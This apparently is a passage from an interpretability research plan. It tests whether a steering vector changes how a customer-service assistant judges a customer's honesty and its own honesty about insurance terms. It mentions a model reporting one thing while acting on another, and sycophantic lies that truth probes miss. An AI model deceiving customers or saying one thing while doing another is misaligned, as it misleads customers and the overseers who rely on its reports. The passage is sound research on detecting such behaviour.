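The test needs at least four kinds of conversation, covering each combination of whether Max lies and whether the shop gives the assistant a reason to lie. Testing only liars would miss an edit that makes the assistant suspicious of everyone. Suppose the unedited model gives Max's story a probability of 0.1 when it is false and 0.9 when it is true. An edit that changes these to 0.5 and 0.9 makes the model worse at detecting lies, while one that changes them to 0.1 and 0.5 makes it worse at recognizing honest customers. Both edits halve the gap between the two probabilities, from 0.8 to 0.4, so the gap alone can't distinguish them.

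The team should switch the edit off while the model answers the question about Max, but keep the edited activations from the conversation. Otherwise the vector could change how candidly the model reports its estimate, and the team would mistake this for a change in the estimate. They should also record whether the assistant grants the refund, because the colour-sorting experiment shows that a model can report one thing and act on another. They could use propositional probes, or a similar method, to check whom the model represents as lying.

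To check the assistant's own honesty, the team should compare its statements with the insurance terms and not rely on a truth probe alone. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth transferred to the others, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases where the user expects a falsehood. Training on all the kinds together fixed most of this. A probe trained on only one kind could misjudge the assistant's answer to a customer who hopes to hear that theft is covered.

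Subtracting the vector for "the other speaker is lying" at the same tokens and strength would be a more informative control than subtracting a random vector. It should make the assistant trust Max more without making it more honest about the insurance. If both vectors have the same effects, q isn't specific to the assistant. The team could then add a courier whom Max accuses of stealing the laptop, to test whether the edit can target a particular person or only the speaker or listener.
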